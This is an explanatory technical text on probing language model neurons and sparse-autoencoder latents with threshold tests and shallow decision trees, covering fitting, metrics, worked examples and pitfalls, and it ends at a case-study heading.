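# Probing language model representations with threshold tests and shallow decision trees

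## What a probe reads: activations, neurons, latents and labels

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It computes long lists of numbers as it processes a text. A probe is a small classifier that uses those numbers to predict some property of the text, such as its language, its topic or whether it is true. Fitting the probe doesn't change the model. The simplest probe, a threshold test, checks whether a single number exceeds a cut-off. A shallow decision tree makes a few such checks in sequence, each depending on the last answer. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, use probes to learn what information a model has computed and at what stage. They like threshold tests and shallow trees because a person can follow every step. It is harder to establish how much a successful test reveals about the model, which depends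 partly on where the numbers come from.

### Activations and neurons

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers with two parts each. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at "bank" can take up something from "river" earlier in the sentence. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that came in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as

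$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$, and the formula leaves out some rescaling steps. The running sum $h$ is the residual stream. For a text of 50 tokens and a model of 30 layers, a researcher can record 1,500 of these vectors, each with hundreds or thousands of coordinates. An activation is one such vector: the numbers a model computes at a given layer for a given token.

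Researchers can also record activations inside the MLP, which in its original form computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.$$

The matrix $W_1$ expands the vector into more coordinates, the function $\sigma$ acts on each separately (the original transformer used ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero), and $W_2$ maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. The vectors $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constants learned in training. A neuron is one coordinate of $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$. Its row of $W_1$ determines which inputs make its value large, and its column of $W_2$ is a fixed vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream in proportion to that value. Many newer models, including Llama 3, use a gated version in which a neuron's value is the product of two weighted sums, one of which first goes through a nonlinear function. A gated neuron's value can be strongly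 negative as well as strongly positive, so a single threshold can pick out only one of these extremes.

Because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, there is some reason to treat individual neurons as meaningful units. There is less reason to treat coordinates of the residual stream this way. As Barez and colleagues point out, no operation there singles out one axis, so a concept may lie along any direction, spread across every coordinate. A threshold test is therefore less promising on a raw residual-stream coordinate than on a neuron.

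### Why one neuron can respond to several things

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A threshold test that used this neuron to detect Korean would also flag many citations.

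The best-known explanation is superposition. On this hypothesis, a model represents more features (properties of the text that help it predict) than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a weighted combination of neurons. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. If few features are present at any one time, the interference between them stays small. With this arrangement, each neuron takes part in many features.

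Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains unproved for large language models, and polysemantic neurons do not by themselves establish it. Bricken and colleagues give a small counterexample, a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D. Only one feature is present at a time, and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires on A alone, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, although nothing is in superposition.

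### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, one remedy is to look for the directions. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train on a model's recorded activations, and it rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder computes

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

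and the decoder rebuilds the activation as

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Here $x$ is the activation and $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction. $W_e$ is the encoder's weight matrix, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned constant vectors, and $d_i$ is the $i$-th direction, a vector of length one. The latent $f_i(x)$ is the amount of direction $i$ in the activation, and it "fires" when it is above zero. Much of the literature calls latents "features", which makes it harder to distinguish what the SAE has learned from what the model represents. Training minimises the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons and focused on one with 4,096 latents.

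That penalty also shrinks the latents that do fire. Later designs avoid this in different ways. A JumpReLU SAE sets a latent to zero unless it passes its own learned threshold, and a Top-k SAE keeps only the $k$ largest values for each activation. These designs matter when someone later puts a cut-off on a latent, because checking whether the latent fires is already a threshold test, with a cut-off set during the SAE's training. In a Top-k SAE, the result also depends on the values of the other latents.

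SAE training uses no labels. People or other language models name a latent afterwards from the texts on which it fires most strongly, so a name like "Korean text" is a hypothesis about the latent. Two SAEs trained on the same model can also learn different latents. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half their latents.

Researchers now disagree about whether SAEs are necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE latents. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread its standard examples of superposition. Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (each sign of a neuron's value, taken separately) have one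 main job, though the figure depends on the treatment of weak activations and on what counts as one job. In the companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave written descriptions of neurons to a judge model, which then predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The contrast passages were random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a related subject.

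Some of this evidence bears only indirectly on threshold tests. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One of their neurons adds the token "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, which is the same effect on the output. But a threshold test uses the neuron's value, which is negative for both texts, so a test that used this neuron to detect scripture would be liable to flag hacking tools too. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to limit the rise in its loss, the measure of its prediction error, to 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons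 needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the count rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even a neuron that is easy to describe is therefore a very small part of what the model computes. Neurons and latents are both reasonable coordinates to try when probing.

### The steps of a probing study

A probing study starts from a property, such as whether a text is in French. The researcher collects texts, labels each one yes or no, runs them through the model, and records the activations at a chosen layer. The probe needs one vector per text, but a text has many tokens, so the researcher either picks one token (often the last) or combines the tokens' vectors, for instance by taking the average or maximum of each coordinate. A fitting procedure then adjusts the probe on some of the labelled texts so that its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The researcher scores the probe on held-out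 texts, which were not used for fitting. A researcher who tries several layers or cut-offs and keeps the best should make that choice on a third set of texts, because the best probe's score on the texts used to select it will overstate its performance.

What the fitting adjusts depends on the kind of probe. A linear probe has a weight for every coordinate and answers yes when

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n > t .$$

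A $k$-sparse probe uses at most $k$ of the coordinates. A threshold test uses one coordinate $j$ and returns yes when $x_j > t$ (or, in the reversed version, when $x_j < t$). Fitting it means finding $j$ and the cut-off $t$. A shallow tree chains several of these tests, and the fitting procedure usually picks them one at a time.

### Measuring a probe

Suppose a researcher tries a threshold test for French on 1,000 held-out texts, 100 of which are French.

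| | Test answers "French" | Test answers "not French" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| French texts | 80 | 20 |
| Other texts | 45 | 855 |

Accuracy is the share of correct answers, (80 + 855) / 1,000 = 93.5%. That is only 3.5 points above the 90% that a test would reach by always answering "not French". Precision is the share of "French" answers that are right, 80 / 125 = 64%. Recall is the share of French texts that the test labels "French", 80 / 100 = 80%. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is 0.71 here. It is low if either precision or recall is low.

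These four measures all depend on the cut-off. Raising it usually increases precision and lowers recall. AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on the cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly drawn French text has a higher score than a randomly drawn non-French text, with ties counting half. A coordinate unrelated to French gets 0.5, and one that ranks every French text above every non-French text gets 1. Using only the table's yes-or-no answers as scores gives an AUC of 0.875. The coordinate's raw values could give a higher or lower AUC, because they also rank the texts within each column. A high AUC does not guarantee that the chosen cut-off is a good one.

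### Where probing came from, and why some probes are so simple

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, traces it to 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The term "probe" comes largely from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image models and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the error rate of linear probes fell almost continuously with depth, from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% on the last block of layers.

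A layer can only transform what it receives, so later layers cannot contain more information about the photograph than the pixels do. But the layers change how easily a linear probe can read that information. A probe's score therefore measures how accessible a property is to that kind of probe, and a different kind of probe may score quite differently on the same activations.

If an activation preserves the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough labelled data can learn any task from it, so its success is little evidence about the model. This is one reason to prefer simple probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a way to measure this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on activations from ELMo, an early language model, to identify each word's part of speech. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy and a small neural network 97.3%.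 Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which tag. The linear probe still reached 71.2%, and the neural network 92.8%. The two probes were about equally good at identifying parts of speech, but the neural network was much better at learning arbitrary tags, though the linear probe also learned many of them.

A threshold test is simpler still, with one coordinate and one cut-off. This leaves it very little room to compute the answer itself, and a person can read it at a glance. Belinkov records the opposite argument, that the strongest available probe is the right choice for measuring how much information an activation holds. A test on one coordinate will also miss a property that the model spreads over twenty. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that, in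 tests on harmful text, single neurons generally beat keyword search as detectors but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### What a clean split might reflect

Suppose a threshold test on one coordinate separates French texts from other texts almost perfectly. The hoped-for explanation is that the model computes something corresponding to "French" and that this coordinate carries it. Testing whether later layers use the coordinate would still require intervening on the model.

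A probe's success could also come from the dataset. If most of the French texts are recipes and most of the others are news reports, a probe can identify French texts well using a coordinate that tracks food. Food is then a confound, a property that is correlated with the label and lets a probe succeed without detecting the label itself. Testing on held-out texts from the same collection won't reveal the problem, because most of the French ones will also be recipes.

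The split could also be a product of the search. A threshold test has few parameters, but choosing its coordinate means trying thousands. A coordinate unrelated to French has a 2/252 chance of perfectly separating five French texts from five others, in one direction or the other. Among 4,096 such coordinates, about 32 should do so by luck. Testing on new texts would rule out nearly all of them. For an SAE latent, the search began earlier, with the training that determined the autoencoder's directions.

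*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a well-known case of such luck. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of regions it tested. Méloux and colleagues point out that probing and SAEs can also yield plausible findings on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Luck explains only part of this. Alain and Bengio had earlier found that the untrained layers of a small digit-recognition network cut a linear probe's error on held-out images from 8% to 2%, because random transformations of an input can make it easier to classify. A probe can therefore succeed on new data because of what is in the input,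 even if the model has learned nothing.

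## How threshold tests and shallow decision trees are fitted and read

Fitting a threshold test means choosing only a coordinate and a cut-off, so a computer can try every combination. A decision tree repeats that search on smaller and smaller groups of texts. *Decision Trees*, a manual page for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, describes a version of CART, a procedure for fitting trees that Leo Breiman and three co-authors set out in a 1984 book.

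### Searching for the best split

The search starts from a table with one row per text, one column per coordinate and a label for each row. A candidate split consists of a coordinate $j$ and a cut-off $t$. It puts the texts with $x_j \le t$ in a left group $L$ and the others in a right group $R$. A good split leaves each group with mostly one label, and an impurity function measures how far a group is from that. If $p_k$ is the share of texts in a group $Q$ that have label $k$, the two usual impurity functions are

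$$H_{\text{Gini}}(Q) = \sum_k p_k(1-p_k), \qquad H_{\text{entropy}}(Q) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k .$$

For a group of texts with two labels, one with share $p$, Gini impurity is $2p(1-p)$. This is the chance of mislabelling a text drawn at random from the group by guessing its label at random in the group's own proportions. Gini impurity and entropy are both zero when the group has a single label and largest for an even mix, where Gini impurity is 0.5 and entropy is 1 bit.

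The score of a split is the average impurity of its two groups, weighted by their sizes:

$$G(j,t) = \frac{n_L}{n} H(L) + \frac{n_R}{n} H(R).$$

A lower $G(j,t)$ means a better test. When $H$ is entropy, the improvement $H(Q) - G(j,t)$ is the information gain, the number of bits the answer to the test provides about the label. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. For every coordinate, sort the texts by their value and try one cut-off in each gap between neighbouring values. (Two cut-offs in the same gap sort the texts identically.)
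2. Compute $G(j,t)$ for each candidate and keep the one with the lowest score.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 inside each of the two groups, using only the texts in that group. Stop at the depth limit, or when a group is pure or too small.

Each final group is a leaf, and the tree assigns each text the majority label of its leaf. With 1,000 texts and an SAE of 16,000 latents, the first step alone has up to 16 million candidate splits, which a computer can check quickly.

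For a single threshold test, this search is exhaustive and finds the split with the lowest impurity. For a tree, it is greedy, meaning it takes the best split at each step without checking whether a worse first split would have allowed a better second one. Finding the best possible tree is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works, so practical software uses the greedy search.

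### A worked example

Take 1,000 texts, of which 200 are about cooking. The starting impurity is $2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$. Suppose the search picks latent A with a cut-off at zero, so that the test is whether A fires. A fires on 180 of the cooking texts and on 40 of the other 800. The weighted impurity after the split is

$$\frac{220}{1000}\cdot 2\cdot\frac{180}{220}\cdot\frac{40}{220} \;+\; \frac{780}{1000}\cdot 2\cdot\frac{20}{780}\cdot\frac{760}{780} \;\approx\; 0.065 + 0.039 \;=\; 0.104 .$$

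The test reduces impurity, measured by entropy, from 0.72 to 0.28 bits, an information gain of 0.44 bits. It detects cooking with a precision of 82% (180/220) and a recall of 90% (180/200).

The algorithm now searches for a second split among the 220 texts on which A fires. Latent B fires on 5 of the 180 cooking texts in this group and on 30 of the 40 others. Splitting on B lowers the group's impurity from 0.30 to 0.12 and gives the tree three leaves.

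| Leaf | Cooking texts | Other texts | Tree's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fires, B does not | 175 | 10 | cooking |
| A and B both fire | 5 | 30 | not cooking |
| A does not fire | 20 | 760 | not cooking |

Precision rises to 175/185, or 95%, and recall slips to 87.5%. The number of errors falls from 60 to 35.

The algorithm also looks for a split among the 780 texts where A does not fire, and the split it finds may not change any predictions. Suppose latent C fires on 8 of the 20 cooking texts in that group and on 12 of the 760 others. Splitting on C lowers the group's impurity from 0.050 to 0.043, but cooking texts remain a minority on both sides, so the tree still predicts "not cooking" for all 780. The split changes only the texts' scores, which affects AUC. A text's score is the share of positive training texts in its leaf, here 40% where C fires and under 2% where it does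 not. A tree of depth two can produce at most four different scores, so many texts tie.

The tree's answers also depend on how much weight each class gets in fitting. The scikit-learn documentation recommends balancing the classes first, so that the tree does not favour the more common one. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a study of individual neurons in the Pythia family of open models, gave both classes equal total weight in all its probes. In the cooking example, each cooking text would then count as much as four non-cooking texts. The group on which C fires would have a weight of 32 for cooking against 12 for non-cooking, so the tree's answer there would change to "cooking", raising recall and lowering precision.

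### What one can read off a tree

Without the split on C, the rule is simple: the text is about cooking if A fires and B does not, and otherwise it isn't. The fitting procedure used only the latents' values and the cooking labels, so it did not test what the latents respond to. If the latents are labelled "food" for A and "restaurant reviews" for B, reading the rule as "about food, but not a restaurant review" adds two untested hypotheses, that A responds to food and that B responds to restaurant reviews.

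A split supports the fairly narrow claim that, in this collection of texts, a value above the cut-off goes with the label at a certain precision and recall. The precision depends on the mix of texts. If only 1% of texts in a new collection are about cooking, and the rule keeps the same recall and false-positive rate, its precision falls from 95% to 41%.

The claim also depends on the choice of negative examples. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a search for a neuron that detects politicians. If all the texts are names of people, some politicians and some not, a neuron for political content in general will separate the two groups as well as a neuron for politicians would. If the negatives are random tokens, a neuron for people in general will also separate them, because few random tokens concern people who are not politicians. A good set of negatives therefore includes near misses,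 such as people who are not politicians and political text that is not about politicians.

A test's errors can suggest what the coordinate tracks. According to Gurnee and colleagues, high recall with low precision suggests that the coordinate tracks something broader than the label or responds to several unrelated things. High precision with low recall suggests that it tracks something narrower, such as French nouns when the label is French text. In the cooking example, an obvious next step is to read the 30 non-cooking texts on which both A and B fire.

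The calculation doesn't use any layers after the one that supplied the coordinates, so a split cannot show whether the model uses latent A.

### Why the choice of coordinates matters

Each split in a tree tests one coordinate, so in two dimensions it can only cut vertically or horizontally. If points are spread evenly over the square from −1 to 1 in both $x$ and $y$, and the label is "yes" when $x + y > 0$, a linear probe with equal weights on $x$ and $y$ separates them perfectly.

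The best threshold test is $x > 0$ (or equally $y > 0$). It is wrong on two triangles, one where $x$ is positive but $y$ is negative and larger in magnitude, and one where the signs are reversed. These cover a quarter of the square, so the test's accuracy is 75%. A decision tree approximates the diagonal boundary with horizontal and vertical steps. The best tree of depth two splits at $x = 0$ and then cuts at $y = -0.5$ on the right and $y = 0.5$ on the left, which gives 87.5%. A tree of depth three can cut the square into four vertical strips with one cut on $y$ in each, which gives 93.75%.

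The same points can be described with the coordinates $u = (x+y)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (x-y)/\sqrt{2}$, which amounts to turning the axes by 45 degrees. The threshold test $u > 0$ then classifies every point correctly, although the new coordinates contain the same information as the old ones.

The gap widens as the number of coordinates grows. If a label depends on whether the sum of $d$ independent, normally distributed coordinates of equal spread is positive, the best threshold test on any one of them has an accuracy of

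$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} .$$

For two coordinates this is again 75%. It falls to 57% for 20 and 53% for 100, although a linear probe is still perfect. A failed split on neurons therefore doesn't show that the information is absent. Gurnee and colleagues found an example when they looked for neurons that separate true from false factual statements. Probes on a few neurons did poorly, and performance kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons, where accuracy reached 90% on the best layer.

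Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether individual neurons are better axes for probing than arbitrary directions. The probes had to distinguish compound words such as "social security" from either word in another pairing. The researchers took the neuron values from early layers of a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and multiplied them by random matrices, so that each new coordinate was a random mixture of all the neurons. Probes on the best individual neurons had higher F1 than probes on the best random mixtures. This is evidence that the neuron axes are special in those layers, at least for this task, which the researchers describe as easy.

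Trees can also succeed where linear probes fail. Suppose the label on the square is "yes" when $x$ and $y$ have the same sign (XOR). No straight line separates the two classes, but a tree that splits at $x = 0$ and then at $y = 0$ on each side classifies every point correctly. The greedy algorithm is unlikely to find this tree, because any first cut on $x$ or $y$ leaves both groups half "yes" and half "no". Since no cut lowers the impurity, on a finite sample the algorithm picks whichever one looks best by chance. The scikit-learn documentation lists XOR among the patterns that are hard for decision trees to learn.

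### From many tokens to one number

The search table needs one value per text, and how the researcher gets that value from the text's tokens changes what the test means.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) uses the last token, because everything the label depends on has appeared by then. The test therefore measures what the model represents at the end of the text. A latent that fired on "simmer" in the middle may be inactive at the final full stop.

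Taking the maximum over all tokens tests whether the latent passes the cut-off anywhere in the text. This catches the word "simmer", but it also makes the result sensitive to text length. A latent that fires on one token in a thousand, regardless of topic, will fire at least once in about 10% of 100-token texts and 63% of 1,000-token texts. If cooking texts tend to be longer than the others, such a latent will look informative about cooking.

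Whether the maximum over tokens or the last token works better can depend on the data. In preliminary experiments at Anthropic, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harmful prompts about biological weapons (*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*). The maximum worked much better than the last token on synthetic test prompts, but worse on a set they call "human". They suggest that the maximum gives the classifier about a hundred times as many active latents per prompt, and so more opportunity to fit quirks of the synthetic training prompts.

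When a label applied to a whole passage, such as its language, Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over the passage's tokens. This average combines how often a neuron is active with how strongly, so it cannot distinguish a neuron that responds to French in general from one that responds only to French nouns. To distinguish these cases, they later recorded the neuron's value on every token.

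A researcher can also binarise the values, replacing each with 1 if it is above a cut-off and 0 otherwise. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) tested this with linear probes on SAE latents summed over tokens. Probes on the binarised values outperformed linear probes on the model's activations and probes on word counts. Keeping only the strongest latents at each token, without binarising, sometimes worked even better.

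Binarising at zero gives a tree only one possible split per latent, fired or not. This reduces the 16 million candidate splits in the earlier calculation to 16,000. The choice between sum, average and maximum also stops mattering, because SAE latents are never negative, so all three are above zero exactly when the latent fires on at least one token. Binarising removes any information in how strongly a latent fires, though a tree may not have used it. In a small tree that Bricken and colleagues published, for example, all the cut-offs were close to zero.

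### Narrowing down the candidates

An SAE can have a million latents, and most have nothing to do with a given label. Researchers therefore often preselect a small number before fitting the probe. Kantamneni and colleagues scored each latent $j$ by the absolute difference between its average value on positive and on negative texts,

$$s_j = \left| \frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{i \in T_1} z_{ij} - \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{i \in T_0} z_{ij} \right| ,$$

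where $z_{ij}$ is the value of latent $j$ on text $i$, and $T_1$ and $T_0$ are the positive and negative training texts. They kept the top 16 latents when they wanted a readable probe and the top 128 when they wanted performance, and then fitted a linear probe to those.

The score is quick to compute, but it favours latents with large values. Suppose one latent has the value 50 on 4% of cooking texts, another has the value 1 on 90% of them, and both are zero everywhere else. The first has a score of 2.0 and the second 0.9. As threshold tests, both have perfect precision, but the first has a recall of 4% and the second 90%. Binarising the values before averaging would rank the latents correctly, with scores of 0.04 and 0.9.

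Preselection uses the labels, so it is part of the fitting and should use only the training texts.

### Choosing the depth

A deeper tree fits the training texts better, but at some point the extra splits fit chance patterns in the sample. Each extra level can double the number of leaves, leaving fewer texts in each. The scikit-learn documentation suggests starting with a depth of three and at least five texts per leaf, and warns that trees tend to overfit when there are few texts and many coordinates. Probing data usually look like this, with hundreds or thousands of texts and many thousands of coordinates.

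Researchers usually choose the depth by fitting trees of several depths and keeping the one that does best on a third set of texts, the validation texts. Bricken and colleagues chose a depth of five this way. A tree of that depth can have up to 31 splits and 32 leaves, so a researcher who wants a rule short enough to read aloud may prefer a shallower tree, even if it performs worse.

An alternative is to grow a large tree and then prune it. Cost-complexity pruning looks for the subtree $T$ that minimises

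$$R_\alpha(T) = R(T) + \alpha\,|\widetilde{T}| ,$$

where $R(T)$ is the weighted impurity of the leaves, $|\widetilde{T}|$ is the number of leaves and $\alpha$ is the price of a leaf. In the cooking example, the split on B adds one leaf and lowers the total impurity from 0.104 to 0.066. It survives pruning if $\alpha$ is below 0.038. The split on A lowers the impurity by 0.216 and survives a much higher price.

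*Decision Trees with Features*, a tutorial notebook from the interpretability company Goodfire, is an example of choosing a tree without a separate validation set. The task was to classify financial news as good or bad for investors, using latents from an SAE on a Llama 3 model. The notebook preselects 85 latents and fits a tree to every single latent, pair and triple, with 98,770 trees for the triples alone. It then reports the tree with the highest F1 on the test half of the data. Many of those test texts were also used to preselect the latents.

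| Depth | Latents in the winning tree | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ending relationships, employment or accounts | 0.686 | 0.583 |
| 2 | new business deals or acquisitions; evaluative language | 0.717 | 0.704 |
| 3 | currency symbols; ending relationships, employment or accounts; suppressed negative emotions | 0.727 | 0.688 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. The classes here were about equal in size, so a classifier that always predicts "good" would have an F1 of about 0.667, and the best tree at depth one barely exceeds that. From depth two to depth three, F1 rises slightly but balanced accuracy falls. Some of the top score will be luck, because it was the highest among many trees scored on the same test texts.

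### Why the chosen split can change

The latents selected in the notebook also change completely from depth one to depth two, and again from depth two to depth three. A reader who saw only one of these trees might conclude that the model judges financial news by acquisitions, or by currency symbols.

Fitted trees are often unstable like this, even without a search over combinations. According to the scikit-learn documentation, small variations in the data can produce a completely different tree. Correlated coordinates are a common cause. Suppose the SAE in the cooking example has another latent, A′, that fires on 178 of the cooking texts and 39 of the others. Its weighted impurity is 0.107, compared with 0.104 for A. Replacing a handful of the 1,000 texts could put A′ at the top of the tree instead of A. The second split would then run on a slightly different group of texts and might use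 another latent instead of B.

Once A is in the tree, A′ is unlikely to appear in it. Among the texts on which A fires, A′ nearly always fires too, so splitting them on A′ would separate very few. A latent's absence from a tree is therefore weak evidence that it is unrelated to the label. Gurnee and colleagues point out the same problem for sparse probes, which can miss neurons that are redundant with the chosen ones. They recommend iterative pruning, which means repeatedly removing the chosen neurons and refitting until performance drops.

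A researcher can measure the instability by refitting the tree on random resamples of the texts and counting how often each latent appears. Averaging the predictions of many such trees gives more stable answers but leaves no single rule to read.

### Linear probes on a few coordinates

A $k$-sparse linear probe is the main alternative for a researcher who wants to use few coordinates. If the latents are binary, it can express the cooking rule with two of them by predicting "cooking" when $A - B > 0.5$. It can also represent the diagonal boundary $x + y > 0$, which a shallow tree can only approximate, but it cannot represent XOR. A tree of depth two can use a different coordinate in each branch, for up to three in total, whereas the linear probe adds evidence from the same $k$ coordinates for every text.

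Choosing the $k$ coordinates is the hard part. There are about 295,000 ways to choose two out of 768, and the number grows quickly with $k$. Gurnee and colleagues compared several shortcuts for choosing them on more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models. The table shows F1 on held-out data, averaged over models and properties, using the best-scoring layer for each.

| How the neurons were chosen | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=4$ | $k=8$ | Seconds |
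| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference in class means | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information with the label | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32 |
| Weights of a full linear probe | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Optimal search with a time limit | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53 |

Mutual information is the information gain from using a coordinate's exact value instead of a single cut-off. The full linear probe had a penalty on the sum of its absolute weights, which pushes many of them to zero. For a single neuron, the difference in means did as well as the optimal search with a fraction of the computation. With eight neurons, the methods that consider neurons jointly scored slightly higher. This comparison somewhat favours the difference in means, because Gurnee and colleagues had already used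 it to narrow each layer to its top 1,024 neurons, and to the top 50 for the optimal search. Eight random neurons reached 0.755, so a good score for a small group of neurons doesn't by itself show that those neurons are special.

### Ranking coordinates

Earlier work on choosing coordinates used word vectors, and often called every coordinate a neuron. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) trained a linear probe on all the coordinates and ranked them by the size of their weights. This ranking is unreliable when coordinates are correlated. If two coordinates are exact copies, a probe can divide the weight between them, which lowers both in the ranking. If the penalty is on absolute weights, the probe may give all the weight to one copy. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) used the elastic net, a mixed penalty that lets correlated coordinates share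 the weight. It found that information about verbs was spread over many coordinates, while information about interjections was concentrated in a few.

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, proposed ranking by performance instead. Dimension selection means finding the set $C$ of at most $k$ coordinates that gives the highest probability to the correct labels of $N$ held-out words,

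$$C^\star = \operatorname*{argmax}_{|C| \le k} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_C\big(v_i \mid h_{i,C}\big) ,$$

where $v_i$ is the label of word $i$ and $h_{i,C}$ is its vector restricted to the coordinates in $C$. A greedy search starts with the best single coordinate and adds one at a time, much as a tree adds splits. If every candidate set required its own neural probe, choosing 50 out of 768 coordinates would take more than 37,000 training runs.

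Their solution was a probe that needs training only once. For each label, such as past or present tense, it fits a multivariate Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, to the vectors of the words with that label. To get the probe for a subset of coordinates, one deletes the entries for the other coordinates from the mean and the covariance matrix. Even on one coordinate, this probe is more flexible than a threshold test, because two bell curves of different widths can cross twice. It can then classify values in the middle as past and values at either end as present.

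Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied this to 36 languages. In multilingual BERT, a language model from 2018, an average of about 35 of the last layer's 768 coordinates held most of the recoverable information about a grammatical property such as tense or number. For fastText, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, about 10 coordinates were enough. In BERT, two coordinates largely separated past from present tense in English.

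The bell-curve assumption doesn't always hold. Adding a coordinate can never reduce the true information about a label, but Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' estimates sometimes fell as they added more. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) found the same drops and also attributed them to coordinates that a bell curve describes badly. An SAE latent, which is exactly zero on most tokens, would be an extreme case. The 2022 paper's method shares one set of parameters across all subsets of coordinates without assuming bell curves, and it generally outperformed the linear method.

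All these studies judged a ranking by how well a probe performed on its top coordinates. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, argued that this mixes up the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. To separate them, they paired the linear and Gaussian probes each with seven rankings: the linear probe's ranking, the Gaussian probe's ranking, a ranking by difference in class means, the reverse of each of these three, and a random order. They ran every pairing on 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer in multilingual BERT.

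In almost half of the combinations, normal rankings beat the random one, which beat the reversed ones, as one would hope. In many of the others, the choice of probe mattered more than the choice of coordinates. Sometimes the Gaussian probe did better with random or even reversed rankings than the linear probe did with its own best coordinates. In other cases the Gaussian probe failed and the linear probe beat it with a bad ranking. Antverg and Belinkov traced part of the Gaussian probe's advantage to memorisation, which they measured with Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. The Gaussian ranking also had some merit, since for small sets of coordinates even the linear probe did better with it than with the linear ranking.

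The ranking by difference in means usually did worse than the other two in these tests. But when Antverg and Belinkov changed the values of the top-ranked coordinates and ran the rest of the model, this ranking was usually the most effective at altering the grammatical property in the model's output, for instance turning "makes" into "made". It also usually required changing fewer coordinates.

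## Case studies of single units and small trees

A high score on held-out texts does not show what a coordinate responds to or whether the model depends on it. Researchers have examined a few units and small trees closely enough to learn more, beginning in 2017 with a language model trained on product reviews.

### The sentiment neuron

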